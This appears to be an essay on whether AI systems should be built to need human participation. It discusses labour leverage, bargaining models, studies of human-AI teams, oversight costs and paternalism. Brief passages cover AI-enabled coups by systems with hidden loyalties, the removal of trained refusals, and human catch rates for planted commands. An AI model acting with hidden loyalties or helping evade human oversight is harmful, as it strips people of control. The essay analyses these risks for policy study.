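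*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) formally models human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that goes to people. This fraction falls to zero as AI takes over the work, but that result follows largely from the model's assumption that human wages decline exponentially. The measure also differs from leverage. Fifty technicians who could shut down every data centre might earn a tiny fraction of labour income and still have a great deal of leverage, while well-paid workers whom a firm could quickly replace would have very little.

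### Coups and the power to refuse orders

Refusal matters most when the work involves force. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. If AI systems could replace them, a very small group might be able to seize power. The danger is greater if the systems obey one leader, have hidden loyalties, or are far more capable than anything available to the leader's opponents.

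Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. Soldiers can overthrow a government that badly mistreats them or the communities they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Automated weapons and surveillance weaken both restraints, and may let a government stop protests before they grow.

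Whether people can stop a plot depends heavily on how many of them it needs and how freely the leader can choose them. Suppose a plot fails if anyone refuses, and each participant has a 90% chance of going along. A plot that needs 50 people succeeds about 0.5% of the time, and one that needs five succeeds about 59%. But if the leader can handpick 50 people who each have a 99% chance of obeying, the plot succeeds about 60% of the time. A rule that each armed drone must have a human operator therefore offers limited protection if the leader needs few operators and appoints them all.

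Real soldiers influence one another, and many plots can survive a few refusals. Human armies have carried out many coups and massacres, so the need for human cooperation is an unreliable safeguard. Davidson and colleagues also recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, which would restore some of the restraint without requiring people. But whoever controls a system's training might be able to remove the refusal.

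### Protecting the roles that connect people

In *Keep humans in the loop*, Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain of the research group Convergence Analysis suggest which roles to protect from automation. They argue that people inside an organisation limit the harm it does because they care about those they deal with. For example, workers object to dangerous instructions, and managers respond to their objections.

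They treat an organisation as a network of people, with a line joining any two who deal with each other. They would rather automate a "leaf", a person with only one connection, than a well-connected "cut vertex", a person whose removal splits the network in two.

Suppose 30 tenants deal with a building manager, who deals with four people at head office. A data-entry clerk deals only with her supervisor. Automating the clerk removes one connection. Automating the manager removes 34 and leaves the tenants unable to reach head office through a person. If the landlord goes ahead anyway, Mckernon and Shovelain would create a way around the machine, such as a phone number for somebody at head office. A reader commenting on the essay suggests considering tasks as well as roles. The landlord could automate the rent reminders but leave the manager to decide what to do about a tenant who has lost their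 job.

The proposal is a sensible way to preserve compassion and the flow of information, though Mckernon and Shovelain offer no measurements to support it. It is less useful for preserving leverage, because leverage does not depend on how many people someone knows. The building manager may have 34 connections and still be easy to replace. Mckernon and Shovelain consider machine maintenance safer to automate because it is solitary, but a maintenance engineer may be the only person who can stop the plant.

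### A bargaining model

Leverage depends on what each side would have if they failed to agree. A simple way to model this is equal-split bargaining, in which each side receives the value of its fallback plus half of whatever the agreement adds. If the two sides produce V together, people's outside option is worth o and the owner's fallback is worth f, people receive

o + (V − o − f)/2 = (V + o − f)/2.

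Suppose joint output is 100 and people could get 10 elsewhere. If the owner would get nothing without them, the agreement adds 90, so people receive their 10 plus half of that gain, or 55. If the owner could get 80 without them, the agreement adds only 10, and they receive 15.

People do the same work and total output is the same in both cases, but they receive 40 less in the second only because the owner has a better alternative. Similarly, in Agrawal and colleagues' model, the possibility of adopting AI weakens skilled workers' bargaining position even if the firm never adopts it.

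Now suppose the machine could produce all 100 alone, and people take part only because somebody has imposed a requirement that they do. The owner's fallback is then 100 minus the cost of removing the requirement. If removal costs 40, the fallback is 60 and the agreement adds 30, so people receive 25. If removal costs 5, the fallback is 95. The owner would have to pay people at least 10 to take part, so removing the requirement is cheaper, and people get only their outside option.

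| Situation (illustrative) | Owner's fallback | People receive | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner produces nothing without people | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| The owner could get 80 without people | 80 | 15 | 85 |
| The machine can do everything, and removing the need costs 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| The machine can do everything, and removing the need costs 5 | 95 | 10, from elsewhere | 95 |

An imposed need therefore gives people leverage only if it is costly to remove. In this example, the cost has to exceed 10, and each unit above that gives people another half a unit.

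The model covers a single period, but an owner may have to pay the removal cost only once. If the 100 is annual output, a one-off cost of 40 spread over ten years is 4 a year, which is too little to give people any leverage. To secure them 25 a year for the whole decade, the one-off cost would have to be 400. A yearly penalty for operating without the requirement would work much better than engineering that is expensive to undo but only has to be undone once.

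The owner also has a reason to look for loopholes. A loophole that cut the removal cost from 40 to 5 would raise the owner's income from 75 to 95, so it would be worth spending up to 20 on lawyers or lobbying to get it. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar efforts to evade several of their own proposals, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on the assets AI systems can own, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices.

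"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes strengthening people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand, better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, and AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests. It calls for research into how an entire society of people and AI systems could continue to serve human values, and acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Even an AI delegate that negotiated very well would have little to bargain with if nobody lost anything when its client refused.

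### Coercion and gatekeepers

Many people in history have had almost no influence even though others badly needed their work. Slave owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers for their wealth. After the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, wages rose in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened serfdom. An owner who needs workers has reason both to pay them more and to stop them from leaving.

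The bargaining model can represent coercion as a worse outside option. If refusing would bring a punishment worth −100, a worker receives (100 − 100)/2 = 0, even though the owner would produce nothing without that worker. The model may still overstate the worker's share, since slaves cannot usually negotiate an equal split. Leverage therefore requires the freedom to refuse, which in an ordinary job means some protection from retaliation and enough money to live on while refusing. A clerk who must approve payments has little leverage if the manager can dismiss her for refusing and give her key to someone else.

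She also has little leverage if four colleagues hold equivalent keys and any one of the five can approve the payment. The owner needs one of them but can do without any particular one, so the keyholders have leverage only if they act together. If all five must approve, each can block the system and demand something in return.

That power may harm everyone else. Agrawal and colleagues tell the story of Almon Strowager, a nineteenth-century American undertaker who allegedly believed that a local telephone operator, the wife of a rival undertaker, was diverting his customers' calls. He invented an automatic switch that eventually eliminated almost all telephone operator jobs, of which there had once been more than 200,000 in the United States. If the story is true, the operator used her leverage to harm a customer, and this led him to invent a replacement for her. The same thing could happen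 to a well-connected person of the kind Mckernon and Shovelain want to protect.

Requiring many people, but not every one of them, would reduce the danger that one dishonest person could stop the system. If it needs approval from any 60 of 100 key holders, 41 of them can stop it by refusing together, but one cannot. But this gives leverage only to the key holders. Other people benefit if the key holders answer to them, perhaps through election or random selection, but not if the system's owner appoints friends.

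### Votes, property and law

People also have influence that does not depend on their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Retired people offer some support for this view, since most no longer work but governments still pay them large pensions and politicians compete for their votes. However, they live in countries that still need other citizens to work and pay taxes, so their example doesn't show what would happen if a government needed nobody.

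*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models how rights might outlast the pressure that produced them. An elite chooses how much wealth to share, and everyone else can revolt. In equilibrium, the elite shares just enough to make revolt not worthwhile, so the threat affects its decisions even though no revolt occurs. But the threat comes and goes, so people have no reason to believe a promise made while it is high unless the elite secures that promise through institutions such as the vote and constitutional rights. The paper cites research by Aidt and Jensen, who found that European extensions of the vote between 1820 and 1938 tracked signs of a revolutionary threat.

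For AI, this suggests that people should secure rights while employers and governments still need them. It is less clear whether those rights would last. European governments in that period kept needing workers and soldiers, and the threat of revolt could return. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state with advanced AI could prevent unrest permanently. They also worry that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to advise them and write the laws.

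States that live on oil revenue are the nearest existing comparison, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, the government provides many citizens with a comfortable living but gives them little say over how it rules. Citizens can therefore prosper without leverage, for as long as the government chooses to provide for them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a windfall, though Norway still needs and taxes its workers.

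The same paper recommends a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to introduce it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The money could support people who lose their jobs, but it would not make the government need them, and a state funded by the tax would depend more on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people relied on the state for their income, the state would gain leverage over them.

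Property gives people an income even if no one needs their work, and savings let them refuse bad offers for longer. But the value of property depends on courts that enforce ownership, and wealthy people can lose influence when the economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position.

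People may also organise before they lose their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' for including feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows or reverses it. He expects fear of AI to produce political movements and perhaps serious conflict well before the technology reaches its predicted level. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

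Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the problem and stop it, but doubt they would, because companies that profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička has good historical grounds for expecting resistance, but his examples don't show how often it would succeed. Resistance seems most likely to succeed early on, while opponents can still disrupt the economy by refusing to work.

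### When people cannot manage without the machine

The bargaining model assumes that people have something to fall back on if the machine stops. Suppose an AI system runs a town's water pumps but needs a key from the town's engineers every morning. The engineers can stop the system by withholding the key. But if nobody remembers how to run the pumps by hand, they would also cut off their own water, so the owner can reasonably doubt that they will do it.

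In the model, people's outside option falls when they come to depend on the machine. If it drops from 10 to −30 because they would suffer without the service, and the removal cost is still 40, they receive (40 − 30)/2 = 5 instead of 25. The machine needs them as much as before, but they have lost most of their leverage because they now need the machine. Keeping people in practice at manual work can therefore strengthen their bargaining position as well as prepare them for emergencies.

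*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they rely on, even if no AI system gains control. For example, engineers who can veto a machine's operation still lack control over their town's water supply if they cannot reliably provide water unless the machine cooperates.

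Some evidence suggests that people will accept dependence on AI in their personal lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over value judgements and personal decisions. In some cases, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word, following instructions about how many hours to wait before replying.

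The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. However, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment positively more often than usual, so training on such ratings could encourage the problem. The researchers analysed each conversation separately and mostly measured the potential for harm. They could not tell how well these users would have managed alone, and they did not test anyone's bargaining power.

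Dependence does not have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to recover it. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill is not always disempowering, giving the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. That person's bargaining position also depends on whether they have another way to navigate if the supplier raises the price or switches off the service. The town could recover much of its leverage without retraining its engineers if it could quickly switch the pumps to a rival system and the two suppliers did not act together.

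## Efficiency costs and the charge of wasteful paternalism

Whoever runs a system that needs people has to pay for their time and wait for their answers, and the results may be worse than the machine would have produced alone. If they are, the people the system serves are also worse off, often without having agreed to it.

### How adding a person changes the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI help did better than people without it by 0.64. But the combination did worse, by 0.23 on average, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence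 interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one of the experiments, an AI system was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right 55% of the time on the reviews and 81% on the birds. Together they scored 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it.

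This is awkward for deliberate interdependence, which adds people to tasks the machine can already do. But in more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so a poor judge could replace a good answer with a bad one. Required participation doesn't have to give a person that power. In the strictest invoice design described earlier, the clerk can hold up a correct payment but can't send a wrong one alone. The experiments also measured qualities such as accuracy, not the value of being able to stop a machine that is pursuing the wrong goal.

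Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older, non-generative ones. The same three researchers have since built a review, run by AI agents, that covers only generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers that are much like the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation.

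The newer figures are somewhat uncertain because AI agents chose and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The comparison with AI alone also uses just 171 of the 1,955 results, since most experimenters never tested the AI by itself.

People might do better with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. In the ten papers that included feedback, the human–AI combination slightly outperformed the better partner (0.12), and in the rest it underperformed (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

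The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 when people also received feedback, though from only 24 results, and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. Berger and colleagues think people need feedback to learn when to trust an explanation. No experiment in the set deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference. If Berger and colleagues are right, the usual approval prompt is a poor way to learn when to trust the AI's explanations, because the person who clicks it seldom finds out how the case turned out.

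### Doctors, AI and the two together

Medicine has some of the most direct comparisons. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave written kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. One group worked alone, while the others answered first, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested 70 doctors with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with theirs. A systematic review, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, pooled studies of people and AI systems reading scans, but only three of the studies tested people with AI help.

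| What the researchers measured | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cases with the right diagnosis in the top three (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Score for diagnostic reasoning (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82% if the doctor went first, 85% if the AI did | 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results |
| Patients with fractures whom the reader identified (*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*) | 83% | 88% | 89% |

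In every row, AI help improved the scores and the AI alone scored highest. The gap between the last two columns varies widely. It was about 20 points for the kidney cases and one point for fractures, and in Everett and colleagues' trial it was small enough to be due to chance.

In the kidney trial, doctors lost accuracy mainly by keeping their own wrong answers when GPT-5's suggestion was right. They corrected 85 of 178 such answers. Automation bias was not the problem, since only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a doctor saw a bad suggestion.

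Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found a similar pattern among 101 American generalist doctors, who wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Access to GPT-5.4 raised their scores, but they still did worse than many AI systems working alone, and they often left out good recommendations the AI had given them. Adding all of the AI's recommendations to the doctors' own plans would have produced better results than either the doctors or the AI achieved. So the doctors knew something the AI had missed, but lost the benefit because of how they combined its recommendations with their own.

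A required human contribution can also make the machine perform worse. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, showed 61 published cases to 21 versions of AI models, with and without a doctor's notes. Notes from an expert raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Notes that omitted that diagnosis lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and by 29.8 for GPT-4o, although the two Gemini 3 Pro versions barely changed. The gain overstates the benefit of expert input, because the expert's notes always contained the right answer and the models could repeat it.

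All of these tests used written cases or stored scans, where somebody had already gathered the relevant facts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The table doesn't show that a hospital would do better without doctors, but a hospital also can't assume that giving a doctor the last word makes the answer safer.

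### The price of oversight

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent doing a customer-service task in banking. Most of the rest is spent on tokens. The estimate covers only one kind of task and excludes fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey does not show how it arrived at the figure.

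A high share for oversight does not necessarily mean a high cost, either. Suppose a run costs 72 cents in oversight, 23 in tokens and 5 in other variable costs. If token prices halve, oversight's share rises from 72% to about 81%, though it still costs 72 cents.

In the same article, McKinsey gives an illustrative case in which a bank uses five to seven agents to open a customer's account. Two to four teams of people still provide oversight, and the cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30. At the midpoints of these ranges, automation saves $80 per customer with the people still there. Even if oversight made up three-quarters of the remaining $20, removing it would save only another $15. A company can therefore keep its reviewers and still get most of the savings from automation, though the extra $15 would still give it a reason to remove them.

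### A break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the machine gets a case wrong, L the loss if nobody catches the error, q the share of errors a person catches, and k the cost of having the person look. Without the person, the expected loss is p × L. With the person it is p × (1 − q) × L, plus k. Participation therefore pays on a single case if

p × q × L > k.

Suppose the machine makes one serious error in 1,000 cases, each error costs €20,000, and a human check costs €4 (six minutes of work at €40 an hour). Without checks, the expected loss is €20 a case, so the person has to catch at least 20% of the errors to cover the cost of checking. The table uses two catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, and these may not apply to other kinds of work.

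| Check (illustrative) | Extra errors caught | Loss prevented per case | Result after the €4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approving prompts | 13.6% | €2.72 | €1.28 worse |
| A person who catches half of the errors | 50% | €10.00 | €6.00 better |
| A person approving prompts, in addition to an automated check | 0.57 percentage points | €0.11 | €3.89 worse |

In the last row, even a reviewer who caught every error the automated check missed would not justify a cost of €4. The check in that experiment stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, so at the same rate it would leave an expected loss of only €2.20 a case.

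The rule also needs a term for the cost of people stopping good work. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues described earlier, reviewers with the most informative screen still rejected about 14% of harmless requests. If each mistaken rejection cost €20 to sort out, these rejections would add an average of €2.84 per case. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rarer.

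An owner can make human review more worthwhile by having people check the riskiest cases. If the riskiest tenth contains 60% of the errors, its error rate is 0.6%, and even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors prevents an average loss of €16.32 per case, compared with about €1.21 in the other nine-tenths. McKinsey expects banks to do something like this, with experts reviewing 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when a new customer joins.

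Checking a sample also makes sense when errors come in batches. Suppose a software fault corrupts all of one day's 5,000 payments, and a clerk looks at 50 of them. If she has an independent 13.6% chance of noticing the fault in each payment she checks, she is more than 99.9% likely to notice it at least once. The rule for single cases understates the value of her check because it counts only the payment in front of her, not the other 4,999 with the same fault. She may still notice too late to stop some of them.

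The answer also depends on who bears the loss. If customers bear €15,000 of each €20,000 error, the owner counts only the remaining €5,000. A person who catches half of the errors then saves the owner €2.50 a case, so the owner drops the check, even though it would save the owner and customers a combined €10 a case.

Participation that fails this test needs another justification. The person approving prompts in the first row costs €1.28 more per case than they save, or €12,800 a month in an office that handles 10,000 cases a month. Preserving skill is not a good reason to keep that step, since clicking gives almost no practice. Where a step does keep people in practice, the owner can compare its net cost with the price of a simulator or a training day.

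Leverage needs a different kind of defence because the owner gives something up so that other people have a say. A calculation of the owner's losses will therefore never show that leverage is worthwhile.

### When the possible loss is enormous

The remaining defence is that people might prevent a rare disaster. Suppose that each case also has a one-in-ten-million chance of starting a chain of failures that costs €1 billion. That adds €100 to the expected loss per case, and a person who catches 13.6% of such events prevents €13.60 of it. The prompts that wasted money in the table would then be worth their cost. But if the chance is one in ten billion, the person prevents only about one cent more per case, which is too little to justify those prompts.

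Nobody can tell these two situations apart by watching the system. To be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster is below one in ten million per case, the office would need about 30 million cases without one, which would take 250 years. The estimate therefore has to come from someone's judgement, which makes it easy to abuse. A safety team that wants to keep its budget can justify any check by imagining a larger disaster, and so can an established firm that wants the law to burden its competitors. An owner who wants to drop the check can put the chance at zero because nothing has happened yet.

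To make the argument harder to abuse, anyone who cites a possible catastrophe to justify human review should explain how the reviewer would notice it. The 13.6% figure came from obvious dangers, and a clerk who sees only a misleading summary may catch no catastrophes. They should also count the disasters that waiting could cause, such as a delayed hospital alert, and show that no cheaper safeguard would work. A payment service that refuses to send more than €50,000 a day caps the daily loss, whatever the clerk notices. Wu and colleagues found that AI models from different companies could improve one another's medical plans, so a second machine is sometimes a cheaper reviewer, though both machines may miss the same errors.

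The argument is still serious when the harm is irreversible and no such ceiling exists. Averages are also a poor guide when the owner could not survive the loss. A company with a one-in-a-thousand chance of bankruptcy each year may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid that risk, as people do when they insure their houses.

### What makes a requirement paternalistic

These costs matter morally as well as financially when someone has to bear them for their own supposed good. Gerald Dworkin's entry on paternalism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives a standard definition, under which one party acts paternalistically towards another if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, because it believes this will make them better off or promote their good. John Stuart Mill gave the classic objection in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society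 may compel people in order to prevent harm to others, but not merely for their own good.

Suppose a government, worried that people are forgetting how to write, requires every AI writing assistant to withhold help until the user has typed 200 words. A tenant who wants to complain to her landlord about the heating now has to do a writing exercise first. She didn't agree to it, and the government imposes it for her benefit, so the rule is plainly paternalistic. The same feature is not paternalistic if a company sells it to people who want to practise and can switch it off. A developer that trains its only model to keep involving users, and gives them no way to stop it, is closer to the government than to the company.

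Rules that protect other people may be wasteful, but they are not paternalistic towards those who must follow them. A law that requires an alert driver in a self-driving car protects pedestrians, who never agreed to take the risk. A rule that requires a clerk to check invoices protects the company and its suppliers.

The distinction is harder to draw when the person a rule protects does not want the protection. A law that forbids a clinic to offer diagnosis by AI alone is what Dworkin called impure paternalism, because it restricts the clinic to protect the patients. A patient who understands the risk and wants the cheaper service can fairly complain that the law overrides her judgement about her own health.

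People can also bind themselves. A company that gives a bank the second key needed to make its payments accepts delays because it doesn't trust itself to be careful when busy. Because the company consented, the arrangement isn't paternalistic, even if its managers later regret it.

Groups can do this too, and leverage may depend on it. In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill imagined workers who would all be better off with a nine-hour day, although each could gain by working ten hours while the others worked nine. He thought a law limiting hours could be justified because it would carry out the workers' own judgement.

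The same reasoning can apply to AI. Suppose each of 1,000 residents saves €4 by choosing an automated service, and each choice weakens every resident's bargaining position by an amount worth one cent. Any one resident gains by choosing it, but if they all do, each saves €4 and loses €10. A rule that kept human workers in the service would leave every resident €6 better off, without anyone claiming to know their interests better than they do.

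That defence depends on its figures, and nobody has measured the one cent. The rule also binds people who voted against it, including those for whom €4 matters more than a share of bargaining power. Calling the rule an agreement doesn't answer their complaint, although the same is true of most taxes. Supporters can reply that free choice also affects other people, because if enough customers choose the automated service, the human one may close and leave the rest without a choice.

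Many requirements have several of these aims at once. To separate them, we can ask whether a rule would still make sense if only the person it restricts could be harmed. If it would, its supporters are relying on paternalism and should defend the paternalism openly.

Designing AI systems to need people may be defensible against the charge of paternalism. Philosophers distinguish hard paternalism, which overrides an informed choice, from soft paternalism, which interferes only when somebody doesn't know what they are choosing. In Mill's example, it is permissible to seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. People who hand work to a machine may similarly not know that they are losing a skill. But Mill's man can cross once he has heard the warning. By the same logic, an employer should test people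 without AI, show them their scores, and let them decide what to do. To justify compulsion, the employer would also have to argue that they can't be trusted to decide, or that others depend on their skill.

### People denied a safer or cheaper service

If an AI system does better alone, a rule requiring a doctor's involvement can hurt the patients it is supposed to protect. If the figures from the kidney trial held in an ordinary clinic, the AI alone would correctly diagnose about 77 of 100 patients, while doctors using it would correctly diagnose about 57. Under the rule, roughly 20 more patients would go without a correct diagnosis, and they might never find out.

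Requiring a doctor's involvement would leave some patients with no service at all. Wu and colleagues estimated that a patient could come to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases if somebody followed an AI system's advice, depending on the model, and in 37% if nobody did anything. Someone who can see a specialist next week has good reason to wait. Someone who can't get an appointment for months, or can't afford one, may go untreated and face the 37% risk.

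Defenders of the rule have arguments beyond the reassurance that doctors provide. A patient can't tell whether the AI is wrong about her case, and more than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' tests were omissions, which are hard to notice because an incomplete plan can look complete. A widely used model's mistake can also affect far more patients than a single doctor's, because the model can repeat it in thousands of clinics on the same day. And if clinics let most patients skip the doctor, they may soon have no doctors for the remaining patients or for when the system fails.

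These are good reasons to keep doctors, but not all of them are reasons to make each patient use one. If society needs practised doctors as a reserve, it can pay for them from taxes, have them handle a share of the cases, and ask for volunteers. A rule that denies a sick person the better diagnosis to keep doctors practised puts the burden of a public good on someone badly placed to bear it. The case for requiring a doctor is much stronger where the doctor still improves the result, and on current evidence from real clinics that may be true of many kinds of care.

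### Make-work and New Jersey's fuel pumps

Critics often compare required participation to make-work, a job that exists mainly to employ someone. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own fuel since 1949, and became the only US state with a complete ban after Oregon relaxed its restrictions in 2023. Drivers elsewhere routinely fill their own tanks, so the pumps don't require an attendant.

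New Jersey's legislature has defended its ban on self-service gas by saying that attendants prevent fires, that customers should not breathe the fumes, and that self-service is hard on elderly and disabled drivers. It also found no conclusive evidence that self-service lowers prices for long. Preventing fires protects third parties, but keeping adults away from fumes they are willing to breathe is paternalistic. The needs of disabled drivers justify having an attendant available, but not forbidding everyone else to use the pump.

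The break-even rule suggests that fire is a weak reason to require attendants. Suppose an attendant costs $20 an hour and serves 15 cars, or $1.33 a car, and a fire does $100,000 of damage. Even if attendants prevented every fire, self-service would have to cause a fire every 75,000 fill-ups for them to be worth the cost. A busy self-service station with 300 customers a day would then have a fire about every eight months, a rate that would be obvious in the other 49 states, which allow self-service.

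The ban also does little for the other aims of deliberate interdependence. Attendants don't maintain a skill that anyone would need in an emergency, and they have little leverage because a station can quickly replace any one of them. The same is largely true of a clerk who clicks through approval prompts behind a good automated check. A clerk who works out each amount independently is different, because she can catch errors that the machine misses.

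Supporters of the ban on self-service fuel have a better argument than fire safety. Many residents like the service, and the job gives a wage to people who might struggle to find other work. Residents may prefer paying a little more for fuel to paying for unemployment, and many unemployed people would rather have a job than a benefit. Critics can reply that the same money could pay for work that people need, such as caring for the elderly, or could go to the attendants directly. Whether it would depends on politics, and attendants have reason to prefer their current wage to a better programme that does not exist.

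If residents like having attendants, stations could offer them without a ban on self-service. Some would probably stop, though, because drivers in a hurry would choose the cheaper self-service pumps, leaving too few customers to pay for attendants. Oregon's compromise lets drivers choose but requires stations in its more populous counties to staff at least half their pumps. A similar rule for AI services would guarantee access to a person without forcing anyone to deal with one. It would keep fewer people involved than a full requirement, and customers who never wanted human service would still help pay for it.

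### Whether taking part has value in itself

Some advocates would keep people involved even if those people caught no errors, learned nothing and gained no leverage. Fourati and colleagues hold that people may value taking part for the creativity, discovery and personal growth it brings. The philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole wouldn't be playing golf. Similarly, someone writing a poem for a friend's wedding may not want a better one written by a machine.

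But the golfer chose to play, and this reason for participation lasts only as long as people value taking part. Few people would find much personal growth in checking hundreds of invoices a week. The argument therefore supports building tools that let people do the work themselves, but not forcing the work on someone who doesn't want it.

Jury service is a harder case for the critics. Courts compel citizens to serve, which is often a burden on them, and many people would object to a trial by machine even if the machine convicted fewer innocent people. They may think that a defendant is owed a decision by people who could one day be defendants themselves, and who can refuse to convict under a law they find unjust. Courts compel jurors to serve for the sake of the defendant and the public, so the compulsion isn't paternalistic, and this reason for it would still hold however much AI improved.

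A critic can accept all this and still ask how many decisions are like a verdict. Sentencing, child custody and going to war plausibly are, but paying a supplier is not, so the value of participation there has to come from what the person adds. Even in court, the value of participation depends on the jurors really deciding. If a machine wrote the verdict and twelve people pressed a button to approve it, the defendant would endure the delay without getting the human judgement that justified it. A defendant who would rather have the more accurate machine still has a complaint, because their freedom is at stake. One possible answer is to let defendants choose, as some American courts already do when they allow a defendant to give up a jury and be tried by a judge.

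## Whether the arrangement survives competition

Even an owner who thinks a human step is worth keeping may have to give it up if rivals do without one. Suppose two insurers are equally accurate, but one settles claims in a minute and the other takes two days because a person checks each claim. Customers in a hurry will choose the first, so the second may have to drop the check to keep them. Critics conclude that deliberate interdependence is unstable, because once one competitor abandons it, the rest have to follow.

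### Why speed counts against people

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives two reasons to expect this. A tool AI only answers questions and leaves people to act, as in the withheld-autonomy design described earlier, while an agent AI acts on its own.

The economic reason relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the slowest remaining part takes up most of the time. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, if a person takes up half of the decision time, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. In the illustrative case below, a person spends 30 minutes on each job while the machine gets faster.

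| Machine's time per job (illustrative) | Total with the person | Total without the person | Speed gained by removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 times |
| 18 seconds | 30.3 minutes | 18 seconds | 101 times |

The person works at the same speed in every row, but the benefit of removing them keeps growing. Gwern points out that an owner may eventually prefer a machine even if it is worse than the person in ways other than speed.

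In "advanced chess", people play with help from computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the players, not all of them grandmasters, mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, human mistakes, including misclicks, decided more and more games by about 2007, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

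Delay matters much less in other work. An invoice due in 30 days can wait half an hour for a clerk, and a company can process thousands at once, so its clerks cost money without slowing it down much. Amdahl's law is therefore more relevant to trading and warfare than to paying suppliers.

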